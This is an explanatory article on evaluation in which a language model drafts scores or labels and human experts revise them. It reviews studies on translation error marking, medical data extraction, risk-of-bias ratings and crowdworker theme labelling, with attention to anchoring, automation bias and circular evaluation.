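# Evaluation in which a language model drafts scores and human experts revise them

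## How a draft-and-revise evaluation works

In a draft-and-revise evaluation, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, first gives every item a score or label. A person then sees the item with the model's score or label and either keeps it or changes it. Research teams and companies use the method to judge search results, translations, student work and the outputs of other AI systems. The method is appealing because expert time is scarce, a model can score thousands of items in an afternoon, and correcting scores looks like less work than starting from nothing.

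People often call this kind of evaluation "human in the loop", but that phrase covers several quite different procedures. Here, the draft score is the model's score, and the reviewer is the person who sees it. People who score items without seeing a draft are scoring from scratch.

### One answer, from draft to final score

Suppose a hospital wants to check how accurately a chatbot answers patients. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen at the standard dose is fine if taken with food. A second language model, usually called the judge, receives the question, the answer and a rubric, which is a written guide to what each accuracy score from 1 to 5 means. The judge returns a 4, with a short note that the dose is correct and the advice about food is sound. A physician sees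 the score and the note, but knows that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The physician lowers the score to 2, which the hospital records as the final score.

Before the judge can draft scores and experts can revise them, someone has to settle several things, starting with the rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention drug interactions, the judge's score of 4 may be a fair reading of it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The developers first based their criteria on online guides to good practice, but found the results too generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts read chatbot outputs beside the judge's ratings, and where they disagreed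 with a rating, they reworded the criterion or adjusted the scale. They made only small edits because they couldn't rerun the judge on the new wording during the session. One expert found it hard to remember that the task was to assess the criteria and not the chatbot. When experts write a rubric this way, the judge's ratings have already influenced it somewhat before reviewers see any items.

The draft can also be a set of marked errors rather than a single number. For translation, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which an annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives the error a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. The reviewers, all professional translators, opened documents that already had marks and could delete, change or add to them. A reviewer can keep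 the whole draft and still lower the score by marking an error that the model missed.

The designer also chooses what the reviewer sees. The physician saw both the score and the reason for it. A designer could show the score alone, or hide both until the physician has committed to a score. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer was after reading a model's argument about it. In the ibuprofen case, a written reason might help the physician see quickly that the judge never considered the warfarin. It might also draw the physician's attention to the dose and the food, which the chatbot got right. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried both showing and hiding the model's labels for sentiment and emotion. Two annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 text fragments, and their agreement with each other and with the model was between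 70% and 80%. They then labelled with the model's labels hidden, and after that went back to correcting visible labels for another 160 fragments. The 70–80% figure comes from the first round, when the annotators could see the model's labels, so it can't be used to tell how much of the agreement came from seeing them.

Designers also choose whether to reveal where the draft came from. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study did not know whether the marks were their own from an earlier round, a colleague's or a program's. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) instead showed participants a figure on each screen for a company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct.

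If several physicians review the same answer, the hospital needs a rule for combining their scores. It can average them, take the majority, or ask the physicians to talk until they agree. A majority vote corrects one physician's mistake, but it helps much less when all three physicians have seen the model's draft score of 4, because any influence from that score affects all of them.

The last choice is what to store. A hospital that keeps only the final score of 2 cannot count how often its physicians changed a draft, or in which direction. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) kept both the draft labels and the corrections in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers about evaluation in language technology. Two models labelled each paper with the concerns it raised, from a list of 22. The models gave identical labels to 217 papers, and a third model settled the other 40.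 The researchers then checked the labels of all 257 papers against the text, looked for concerns that the models had missed, and recorded each correction and its reason beside the original labels. This is a full draft-and-revise design because a person reviewed the draft labels for every paper, including the 217 on which the models agreed.

### Filtering, routing and blind checking

Three other designs combine models and people without meeting that description.

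In filtering, the model decides which items people see. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, built a test set of requests in which chatbot users asked for changes to a document or a piece of code. A model read each of 97,965 conversations three times to find the last such request, and Kikuta kept only the 18,992 conversations in which all three readings picked the same one. People don't normally correct a filter's mistakes, because they don't see the discarded items. At a later stage of the project, however, a human annotator looked at 50 samples that a model had rejected and judged 28 of them to be clear, valid requests. Kikuta accepts this loss in order to get a clean test set. The loss would matter more to a hospital that wants an average over all its chatbot's answers.

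A filter can also save little work. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested language models as a first screen for incomplete answers from medical chatbots, so that clinicians would need to read only the answers the models flagged. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. The best of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, so the result illustrates the risk of using a weak judge more than a limit of the design.

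Routing sends people only the items on which models are unsure or disagree. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on 1,730 cases in which a model had corrected a learner's sentence differently from the official answer key. Two other models judged which version was better, or whether both were equally good. When the two judges agreed, as they did in 64% of cases, their verdict was final. Two human evaluators judged the rest and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The researchers reasoned that requiring two models to agree guards against the bias of either one, which is true if only one of them has the bias. An error that both judges make never reaches a person. The study gives some reason to worry about such shared errors, because two of the models it tested as correctors, from different companies, succeeded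 and failed on almost the same types of grammatical error.

In blind checking, people score a sample of items without seeing the model's scores, and researchers then compare these blind scores with the model's. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used a model as a judge to label medical answers as safe or unsafe. Three physicians then rated some of the answers, seeing only the case and the reply, and their majority rating served as the human verdict. The first two sets, of 120 and 90 answers, had been built around the judge's labels and held too few answers that physicians considered unsafe. The researchers therefore drew 72 more without reference to any judge's label, from conditions likely to produce unsafe answers, so that they could estimate how many unsafe answers the judge caught.

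The physicians in that study evaluated the judge but did not change its labels. In the ibuprofen example, the physician's 2 replaces the judge's 4, so the physician's score corrects the label and can also be used later to assess the judge.

### Agreement, kappa and validity

The simplest way to compare two scorers is to count how often they give the same score. The trouble with this count, called agreement, is that two scorers will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

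κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In a blind check by Kikuta, for example, a human annotator decided in 100 cases whether a predicted request matched what the user really asked for, without seeing a judge model's earlier decisions on the same question.

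| | Human: match | Human: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: match | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Judge: no match | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The judge and the human agreed on 46 + 47 = 93 cases, so p_o is 0.93. The judge's label was "match" in 50% of cases and the human's in 49%, so by chance both labels would be "match" in 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.245 of cases and "no match" in 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.255. This makes p_e 0.245 + 0.255 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86.

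If a chatbot is nearly always right, the cells in the same positions might be 91, 4, 3 and 2. Agreement is still 93%, but two scorers who each mark about 95% of items "accurate" will agree on roughly 90% of all items by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.33. On a five-point scale, plain kappa also treats a 4 against a 2 as no worse than a 4 against a 5. Weighted versions of kappa correct for this.

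Neither figure shows that the scores are right. The two models that labelled papers for Dhar and colleagues agreed on 84.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.835, and the researchers say that this does not measure accuracy. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. An accuracy score that is actually based on how confident the prose sounds has poor validity, however well the scorers agree. Scorers can also give the same verdict while measuring different things. When models and clinicians in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* both called an answer incomplete, they named the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% they had entirely different concerns.

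Scoring errors can be random or systematic, and the two kinds call for different remedies. A tired physician may score one answer a point too high and the next a point too low, but over hundreds of answers these random errors roughly cancel. A systematic error recurs in the same direction or on the same kind of item, so averaging doesn't remove it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes an example in which a language model served as one of two annotators. Across fifty judgements, the model used only three of the five available labels, never choosing "degraded" or "already correct", while one human annotator used four and another used all five. The researchers replaced the model. If the hospital's judge routinely overlooks drug interactions, its average score will be too high whether it scores ten answers or ten thousand.

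### How a reviewer can go wrong

A reviewer can undercorrect, by leaving a wrong draft score unchanged, or overcorrect, by changing a right one. Beck and colleagues define the undercorrection rate as the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate as the share of right drafts that the reviewer changes. If the judge scores 100 answers, 80 of them correctly, the undercorrection rate is calculated from the 20 wrong scores and the overcorrection rate from the 80 right ones.

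| | Draft right (80) | Draft wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer keeps it | 76 | 9 (undercorrection) |
| Reviewer changes it | 4 (overcorrection) | 11 |

The undercorrection rate is 9/20, or 45%, and the overcorrection rate is 4/80, or 5%. Revision has raised the number of right scores from 80 to at most 87. The number could be lower because a reviewer may change a wrong 4 to a 3 when it should be a 2. The overall figure of 87% looks respectable, but readers can infer little from it about the undercorrection rate. To compute either rate, researchers need another source for the right scores. Beck and colleagues had one because experts had already established the emissions figures. No answer key exists for rating the accuracy of medical advice on a five-point scale, which is one reason so many studies report agreement instead.

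Psychologists have two main explanations for undercorrection. The first is anchoring, in which a number or label seen first pulls later judgement towards it. A physician who would have given the ibuprofen answer a 2 from scratch may start from the 4, move down until the score seems tolerable, and stop at 3. This can happen even to someone who has no special trust in the source. The second, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and it does depend on trust. The physician assumes that the system is probably right and reads the answer less closely. The research that Beck and colleagues review suggests that anchoring grows stronger when people have little time, and that automation bias grows when people see a system's strengths before its weaknesses. They also describe an opposite tendency, aversion to algorithms, which would lead a reviewer to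 overcorrect. People who have seen a program make a mistake avoid it even where it outperforms humans.

### Older forms of the method

The draft-and-revise method is older than language models. Researchers who build text corpora, large collections of text with labels for grammar or meaning, have long let a program label the text first and paid people to correct the result. They call this pre-annotation. Fort and Sagot studied it in 2010 for part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. According to Beck and colleagues, they found that the errors left after pre-annotation were more systematic and less random than the errors people made when labelling without it. In the following years, other groups tested how pre-annotation affected speed and bias in labelling clinical notes and announcements of medical trials.

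Survey statisticians faced the same problem, but with a person rather than a program making the first decision. When a survey asks about occupation, coders turn answers such as "I mend lorries" into numerical codes, and they make many mistakes. By the 1980s statistical offices had two standard ways to check the codes. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the first coder's decision and confirms or changes it. In independent verification, the second coder works without seeing it. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) compared the two methods in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*. They wrote that dependent verifiers detect too few errors, and that independent verification reduces this problem but costs more, is harder to administer and introduces errors of its own. They hoped that understanding the psychology better would allow statistical offices to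 fix dependent verification, the cheaper method.

Their account of that psychology has four principles, which Beck and colleagues applied to AI. People try to spare themselves mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it thoroughly, especially if rejecting it means extra work. They rely on rules of thumb instead of weighing each case, which tends to make their errors systematic. Liking a source, being familiar with it or thinking it competent can override their reasoning about it. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so when a suggestion looks odd, they assume there is a reason for it and leave it alone. Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, two of the four researchers on the 2012 paper, also worked on the 2025 paper, which tested the first three principles in an experiment with 2,784 participants.

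### Four views of the method

Researchers now hold four views of draft-and-revise evaluation. Riley and colleagues take the most favourable view, that a good draft helps reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss, so they score better with it than from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) supports a less favourable view, since the annotators in its experiment moved their labels towards the model's suggestions. On this view, a draft biases the reviewer, and the reviewer's approval makes the final score seem more trustworthy than it is. A third group thinks the human step adds too little to justify paying for it, and cites studies from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines. The fourth view is that people and models should score separately, with a modest number of blind human scores used to estimate the model's errors and correct for them statistically.

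They differ on three questions. The first is what it means when reviewers who have all seen the same draft agree with one another more than people who score from scratch. The reviewers may have moved closer to the truth or only closer to the draft, and the first two views differ on which. The second question is which errors reviewers catch. If they reliably notice that the judge ignores drug interactions, the case for blind scores is much weaker; if they mostly fix isolated slips, the model's worst faults remain in the final scores. The third is how much work the method saves. The physician still has to read the patient's question and the chatbot's answer before deciding whether 4 is right, and that reading may be most of the work.

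## The case that reviewers score better with a draft

People who score from scratch often go wrong by missing things. A physician on the fortieth chatbot answer of the day may not notice that it never gives a maximum dose, because nothing in the text draws attention to the omission. A scorer has to search the whole text to find a fault, but only has to look in one place to check a fault that is already marked. A draft that is right about half the time can therefore still help, and a model can produce it at almost no cost. The reviewer quickly rejects the bad marks, keeps some good ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and has attention left to look for what the draft missed.

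Some fields already pay people for two readings. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Most evaluation projects can't afford that, so they need to know whether a model can replace one of the two people.

### Marking errors in translations

Riley and colleagues, who work at Google, tested this with translations. Their translators highlight errors without giving an overall score. A formula then weights each error, mainly by whether the translator called it major or minor, and adds up the weights for each segment of text. A single missed error can therefore change a score a great deal. If a major error counted for five points and a minor error for one, a segment with one major and two minor errors would score 7, but only 2 if the translator missed the major error.

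The texts were news articles from a 2023 competition for automatic measures of translation quality. The researchers used 100 English segments with 13 German versions each, and 247 Chinese segments with 16 English versions each. In both sets, a human translator produced one version and machines produced the rest. Three professional translators first marked each document from scratch. Two programs also marked the machine translations. One prompted GPT-4, and the other was a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with extra training on translators' marks from earlier years.

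In the revision round that followed, one of the three translators on each document revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised an automatic draft, each from a different program. The table shows the results as percentages of the marks in the draft, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

| Source of the draft | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
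|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81.3 / 83.4 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another translator | 61.9 / 67.3 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| A program | 48.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

The translators kept most of their own marks, fewer of a colleague's and about half of a program's, without knowing where the marks came from, so they clearly weren't approving whatever they saw. The top row is the best evidence for a second reading. Translators who reviewed their own finished work deleted about a tenth of their marks but added 30% to 41% more, so on the first pass they had overlooked far more than they had wrongly marked.

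The bottom row is harder to interpret because the programs had marked so few errors, which makes the additions look large. Translators working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as the programs did. After deletions and additions, the revised automatic drafts contained roughly 2.5 times the original number of marks for Chinese–English and 2.8 times for English–German. These figures are approximate because the percentages are averages over translators, but they are close to what people found with no draft. An automatic draft did not lead translators to mark more errors in total. If it helped them, it must have changed which errors they marked or how precisely they marked them.

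### False errors planted in the draft

A reviewer might trust the existing marks and spend all their effort adding new ones. To check for this, the researchers planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Each covered one or two tokens that none of the three translators had marked, and had a random category and a severity of "major". The researchers added them to the marks of whichever translator had found the most errors.

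The researchers expected translators to keep almost none of the planted false errors. On average, translators kept 12.8% in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few people raised these averages considerably. The median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one English–German translator kept 78.8%. A project with three or four reviewers could easily include someone like that, and its managers wouldn't find out without planting errors of their own.

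These rates are probably lower than they would be with real drafts. A random highlight on a correct phrase, labelled as a major error in a random category, is about as easy to reject as a false mark can be. When a language model wrongly marks a phrase, the phrase usually looks a bit odd, which makes the mark harder to reject.

### Agreement with marks that no program had drafted

Translation errors have no answer key either, so Riley and colleagues measured quality by agreement between translators, and they were careful about which translators they compared. Two translators who had each revised a different program's draft agreed more than two who worked from scratch, but similar tendencies in the two programs may have swayed both translators the same way.

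The researchers therefore used marks that people had both drafted and revised as a stand-in for the truth. For example, they took B's revision of C's marks and compared how close A came to it when working from scratch and when revising an automatic draft. The program had no part in drafting B and C's marks, so if its draft merely pulls A towards the program's mistakes, A should end up further from B's revision.

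They measured closeness in two ways. Character F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two sets of marks cover the same characters, with half credit where the severities differ. Ranking agreement measures how often two sets of scores agree on which of two translations is better, or that they are equal. The table compares A's marks with B and C's.

| Measure | A from scratch | A revising A's own marks | A revising an automatic draft |
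|---|---|---|---|
| Character F1, Chinese–English | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.375 |
| Character F1, English–German | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.428 |
| Ranking agreement, Chinese–English | 0.530 | 0.553 | 0.552 |
| Ranking agreement, English–German | 0.579 | 0.641 | 0.630 |

With an automatic draft, A came closer to the human marks on every row than when working from scratch. The researchers also reversed the comparison, testing B's work against A's revision of A's own marks, and found smaller gains. For Chinese–English, character F1 stayed at 0.337 and ranking agreement rose from 0.528 to 0.530. For English–German, character F1 rose from 0.384 to 0.401 and ranking agreement from 0.598 to 0.632. The researchers conclude that automatic drafts improve human marking without extra human work. These figures suggest the same, more strongly for English–German than for Chinese–English.

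The middle column of the table weakens that conclusion. The translators who revised automatic drafts had already marked the same translations from scratch in the first round, so the right-hand column combines the effect of a draft with the effect of a second look. The middle column shows the results of a second look without a program's help. Its ranking agreement, which matters most to someone choosing between translation systems, is as high as with the automatic draft or slightly higher. The automatic draft does better only on character F1. This may be because the programs, one of which had learned from thousands of human marks, helped translators place the edges of their highlights more conventionally without changing their view of which translation was better.

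In actual use, a reviewer would first see the translation together with the draft, but no one in the experiment did. The same problem affects the timings. Revising an automatic draft took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, but the translators had already seen the documents.

### Could extra marks raise agreement by themselves?

Agreement on highlighted text can rise just because translators highlight more text. Suppose two translators each highlight 10% of the characters at random. Of the characters one marks, the other will have marked 10% by chance, so their character F1 will be 0.10. If both highlight 13% instead, it rises to 0.13, though neither has become better at finding errors.

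When translators revised human drafts, either their own or each other's, the total number of marks grew by roughly 19% to 34%. For Chinese–English, character F1 was 0.359 between two revised sets and 0.306 between two sets made from scratch. For English–German, it was 0.394 and 0.324. If translators mark about a tenth of the text, the extra marks could raise F1 by 0.02 to 0.03 through chance alone, which is a good part of each gain but not all of it. Ranking agreement doesn't inherently rise with the number of marks, and it also increased, from 0.526 to 0.566 for Chinese–English and from 0.572 to 0.659 for English–German.

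The worry mostly does not apply to automatic drafts, because translators who revised them ended up with about as many marks as translators who started without a draft.

### How far the translation result carries

The human marks used as the standard are a proxy for the actual errors. They include what careful people notice on a second reading, but not errors that both B and C overlooked. If a program catches such an error and A rightly keeps the mark, A's agreement with the standard falls. The method may therefore undervalue a good draft, and it can't reveal a fault that people and programs both tend to miss.

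All the reviewers were professionals who regularly do this kind of marking, and Riley and colleagues warn that less experienced people may behave differently. They also argue that experts have less room to improve, so any gain is more impressive than it would be in the earlier work on AI-assisted error span annotation, whose simpler scheme has no categories and may suit non-experts. The texts were all news. Both programs were reasonably good, and a worse draft might be no better than none.

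The models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also old. They marked too few errors, so the translators mainly had to add missing ones, which translators are good at. A current model would probably find many more errors, which strengthens the argument that a draft can show people what they would miss. But reviewers would also have more plausible marks to judge and fewer gaps to fill. The planted errors would then be more relevant than the additions, because they test whether a reviewer will delete a false mark.

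### Label suggestions for German students

An earlier study tested reviewers with less experience. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to label tweets about the pandemic as unrelated to government measures, mentioning them neutrally, supporting them or opposing them. (This Beck is not the one who worked on *Bias in the Loop*.) Seven students worked without suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a German version of BERT, an early language model, which the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The other seven saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's own labels.

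The results appeared to favor drafts. On 60 control tweets with known expert labels, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model, and 83% with the model that kept learning. Agreement among the students, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.48 without suggestions, 0.78 with the fixed model, and 0.65 with the model that kept learning.

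But the control tweets came from the 200 on which the researchers had trained the model. Its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other, whereas it was right only 68% of the time on tweets held back from training. The students would have scored 97% and 94% if they had accepted every suggestion, so their revisions made an almost perfect draft worse. The experiment shows that a very good draft helps novices, but it provides little evidence about what they do with a bad one.

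There are some signs that the students kept thinking. Those who saw the fixed model's suggestions accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting. They often corrected the model when it mistook tweets for comments on government measures, such as one about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip. But one student in the third group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. The researchers removed that student's labels, which was sensible for building a dataset but makes reviewers look more careful than they were.

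### Data extraction for medical reviews

The most direct comparisons with human-only work come from medicine. A systematic review gathers the trials that bear on a medical question, and someone has to copy details from each one, such as the number of patients, the dose and the results. This is called data extraction. It needs less judgement than scoring a chatbot's answer, but the work is easier to check because an extracted number is usually either right or wrong.

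*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, run inside six reviews already under way. In one arm, versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data and a person verified the result. In the other, people did all the work. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the assisted arm was 91.0% accurate and the human-only arm 89.0%. The assisted arm also captured more of the data it should have, 89.4% against 86.5%. This fits the argument about omissions, and missed items were the most common error in both arms. Serious error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

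Two points of accuracy is a modest gain, and it is less certain than it looks. The published margins of error, about 0.6 points either way, match a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent. But the items came from only 63 studies, around 150 from each, and a confusingly written trial report will produce many errors. The standard of truth was also partly human, since an earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes it as "enhanced human data extraction". Still, the people who judged the extractions did not know which method had produced them. The safest reading is that verified drafts were at least as accurate as human work and took less time.

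Smaller studies add little evidence about accuracy. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which five specialists in Japan summarised and assessed papers on mpox, sometimes with a summary drafted by OpenAI's o3. Accuracy was 100% with and without the draft, so the task was too easy to show a difference. The specialists took 27.5 minutes on average with the draft and 34.5 without, but there were only 20 tasks, so the difference could have been due to chance.

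Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, report much larger effects for their own system, with accuracy 23.5% higher and time 63.4% lower. Their user study had two participants, who each extracted data from five papers by hand and corrected drafts for five others, so one or two awkward papers could have changed the result substantially. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a saving of 22 minutes per study after counting the time for the human check. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) sets out the plan for another comparison.

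### Drafted ratings of bias in trials

Reviewers of medical evidence also judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct may have distorted the result. They might ask whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, or whether too many dropped out. Experts often disagree about such questions, so this task is much closer to rating a chatbot.

*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts answers to a standard list of 22 questions and shows passages from the trial report as evidence. Two experts used it on 276 trials, with drafts from GPT-3.5. The drafts were weak, but the experts did not defer to them. They replaced 42.4% of the answers, and the number of trials rated as high risk fell from 101 to 47. It is less clear whether the drafts helped. When both experts assessed the same 20 trials with the tool, their agreement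 was modest (kappa 0.40), and earlier research had found similar agreement among experienced reviewers without drafts. The experts felt that the tool freed time, which they spent looking for better evidence, but the researchers measured neither the time nor the quality of the result.

*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared revised ratings with a reference standard. Two experienced reviewers had independently rated 24 trials and resolved their disagreements, giving 161 ratings of low, unclear or high risk. Two clinicians who hadn't seen those ratings then used a small model trained for the task. Each clinician picked out the relevant passage, and the model drafted a rating with a quotation and a short explanation. The clinicians' revisions raised accuracy from 73.9% to 82.0% for one and from 73.3% to 84.5% for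 the other.

Neither clinician made a correct draft score wrong, so the overcorrection rate was zero. But the first fixed only 13 of 42 wrong drafts and the second only 18 of 43, leaving 69% and 58% still wrong. The first clinician spent 330 minutes choosing passages and 52 minutes checking the ratings, about 20 seconds each. The whole process, including the model's running time, took the two clinicians 455 and 488 minutes. The two experienced reviewers had spent 947 and 1,088 minutes rating the same trials from scratch.

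That halving of time comes from comparing different people, and so would any comparison of quality. Before discussion, the experienced reviewers agreed with each other on 149 of the 161 ratings, or 93%. The clinicians, with their drafts, agreed on 77%. Part of the gap must come from experience, since the reviewers had each taught evidence-based medicine for more than ten years and had settled their criteria in advance. The clinicians also chose different passages, so they didn't always see the same draft. The study shows that clinicians improved on the model's ratings, but testing whether the model improved the clinicians' ratings would require similar clinicians to rate trials without it. Li and colleagues suggest a comparison of that kind for future work.

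## The case that a draft biases the reviewer

A physician scoring from scratch asks what score the ibuprofen answer deserves, while one who sees a draft score of 4 asks whether 4 is acceptable. Both questions lead to the same score when the model has made a plain mistake. But many chatbot answers could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, and a physician who would have given a 3 has little reason to change a 4. If the model tends to give higher scores than physicians would, this will raise the final scores of hundreds of answers.

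Critics argue that a plausible draft changes what the reviewer will accept, so the final scores move towards the judge model's. This shifts anything the hospital calculates from the final scores. The chatbot's average goes up, and the judge looks more accurate because the hospital is comparing the judge's scores with final scores that started out as the judge's own. This can happen even when everyone is careful, and the hospital can't detect it by checking scores one at a time, because each is defensible.

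In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe a worse case, the "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired reviewers give in to automation bias and stop checking the labels. They suggest measuring it by comparing labels people made alone with labels people approved.

### Themes in conversations about Covid

Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara made that comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the number as 350.) The main texts were 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about vaccines and help during the pandemic. Community workers had written a list of 20 themes, such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt with every theme they thought applied, and a theme normally counted if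 at least three of them chose it.

A control group worked without suggestions, while three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them in a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags". Another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". The last group saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers then repeated the "Suggested tags" version twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and once with excerpts from conversations in Boston.

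Their main measure was overlap, the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the crowd also chose. The right-hand column gives the range across the three ways of showing suggestions.

| People who had to choose the theme | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the group with highlighted answers, so the strongest form of suggestion produced the most unanimity. The measure covers only themes that GPT-4 suggested, so the figure does not mean that five people agreed about 38% of the excerpts. Overlap would also rise if people ticked more boxes. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

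People took longer with suggestions, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. The control group spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for people shown highlighted answers, 78 and 79 for those shown the two kinds of list, and 91 for those shown Llama's suggestions. For the Boston excerpts, the average rose from 72 seconds to 84. Everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for the extra time.

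People who saw GPT-4's suggestions for the New York excerpts said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. They did about as well as the control group on the questions that the researchers had mixed in to check basic understanding. But the researchers had built those questions from cases on which nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed. A draft is unlikely to change people's minds about such cases, so a project that relied on similar checks would have found nothing wrong.

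### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

The shift does the most damage when the revised labels are used to score the model that drafted them. Schroeder and colleagues reproduced this circular evaluation. GPT-4 labelled the excerpts, and people saw its labels as they made their own. The researchers then treated the majority's labels as correct and scored GPT-4's original labels against them.

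They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the answer key) and recall (the share of the answer key's labels that the model gave).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no label matches. One of the themes, "Basing decisions on data", covers speakers who mention research or evidence when they explain a decision about vaccination. The control group gave it to 4 excerpts, and the group with the plain list gave it to 19. The published F1 scores fit these counts only if GPT-4 had suggested the theme for 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the control group chose. (An appendix gives GPT-4's count as 12, but 12 labels could not produce those scores.)

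| Answer key | Labels in the key | Shared with GPT-4's 18 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made without suggestions | 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Made with GPT-4's suggestions | 19 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both rows, and only the answer key differs. Across all 20 themes, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions.

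The conclusions about the speakers changed as well. Among the three personal motives for vaccination on the list, "Basing decisions on data" was a distant last in the unaided labels but joint second in the revised ones. The revised labels might therefore lead a health department to spend more on explaining the evidence, which it probably wouldn't do based on the unaided labels.

Using one model to draft the labels and testing another would reduce the problem without removing it, because an answer key biased towards GPT-4 will probably be biased towards Llama too. When the researchers scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, so the two models' labels were closer to each other than either set was to the unaided crowd's.

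Circular evaluation also occurs without a reviewer, as Dietz and colleagues showed with search systems. They took 60 entries from a 2024 TREC task and reordered each system's results using labels from Umbrela, a tool that asks a language model how relevant a text is to a query. The reordered results were better by human judgement. But when scored with Umbrela's labels, twelve systems got more than 0.95 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, while the same twelve got between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Before the reordering, the two sets of labels gave different answers about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. Afterwards, they did so in 18%. A human reviewer should reduce the problem, but Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that much of it can remain.

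At least one published paper has validated a model against annotators who had seen its labels, which is circular. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* found that hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly but made annotation take about 50% longer, so it went back to showing them. It then reported agreement of 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and the two annotators as strong alignment with human judgement. The annotators agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.79, as one would expect if both had started from the model's labels. The small drop in the blind round suggests that showing the labels inflated agreement only modestly in this case, though that round covered few texts.

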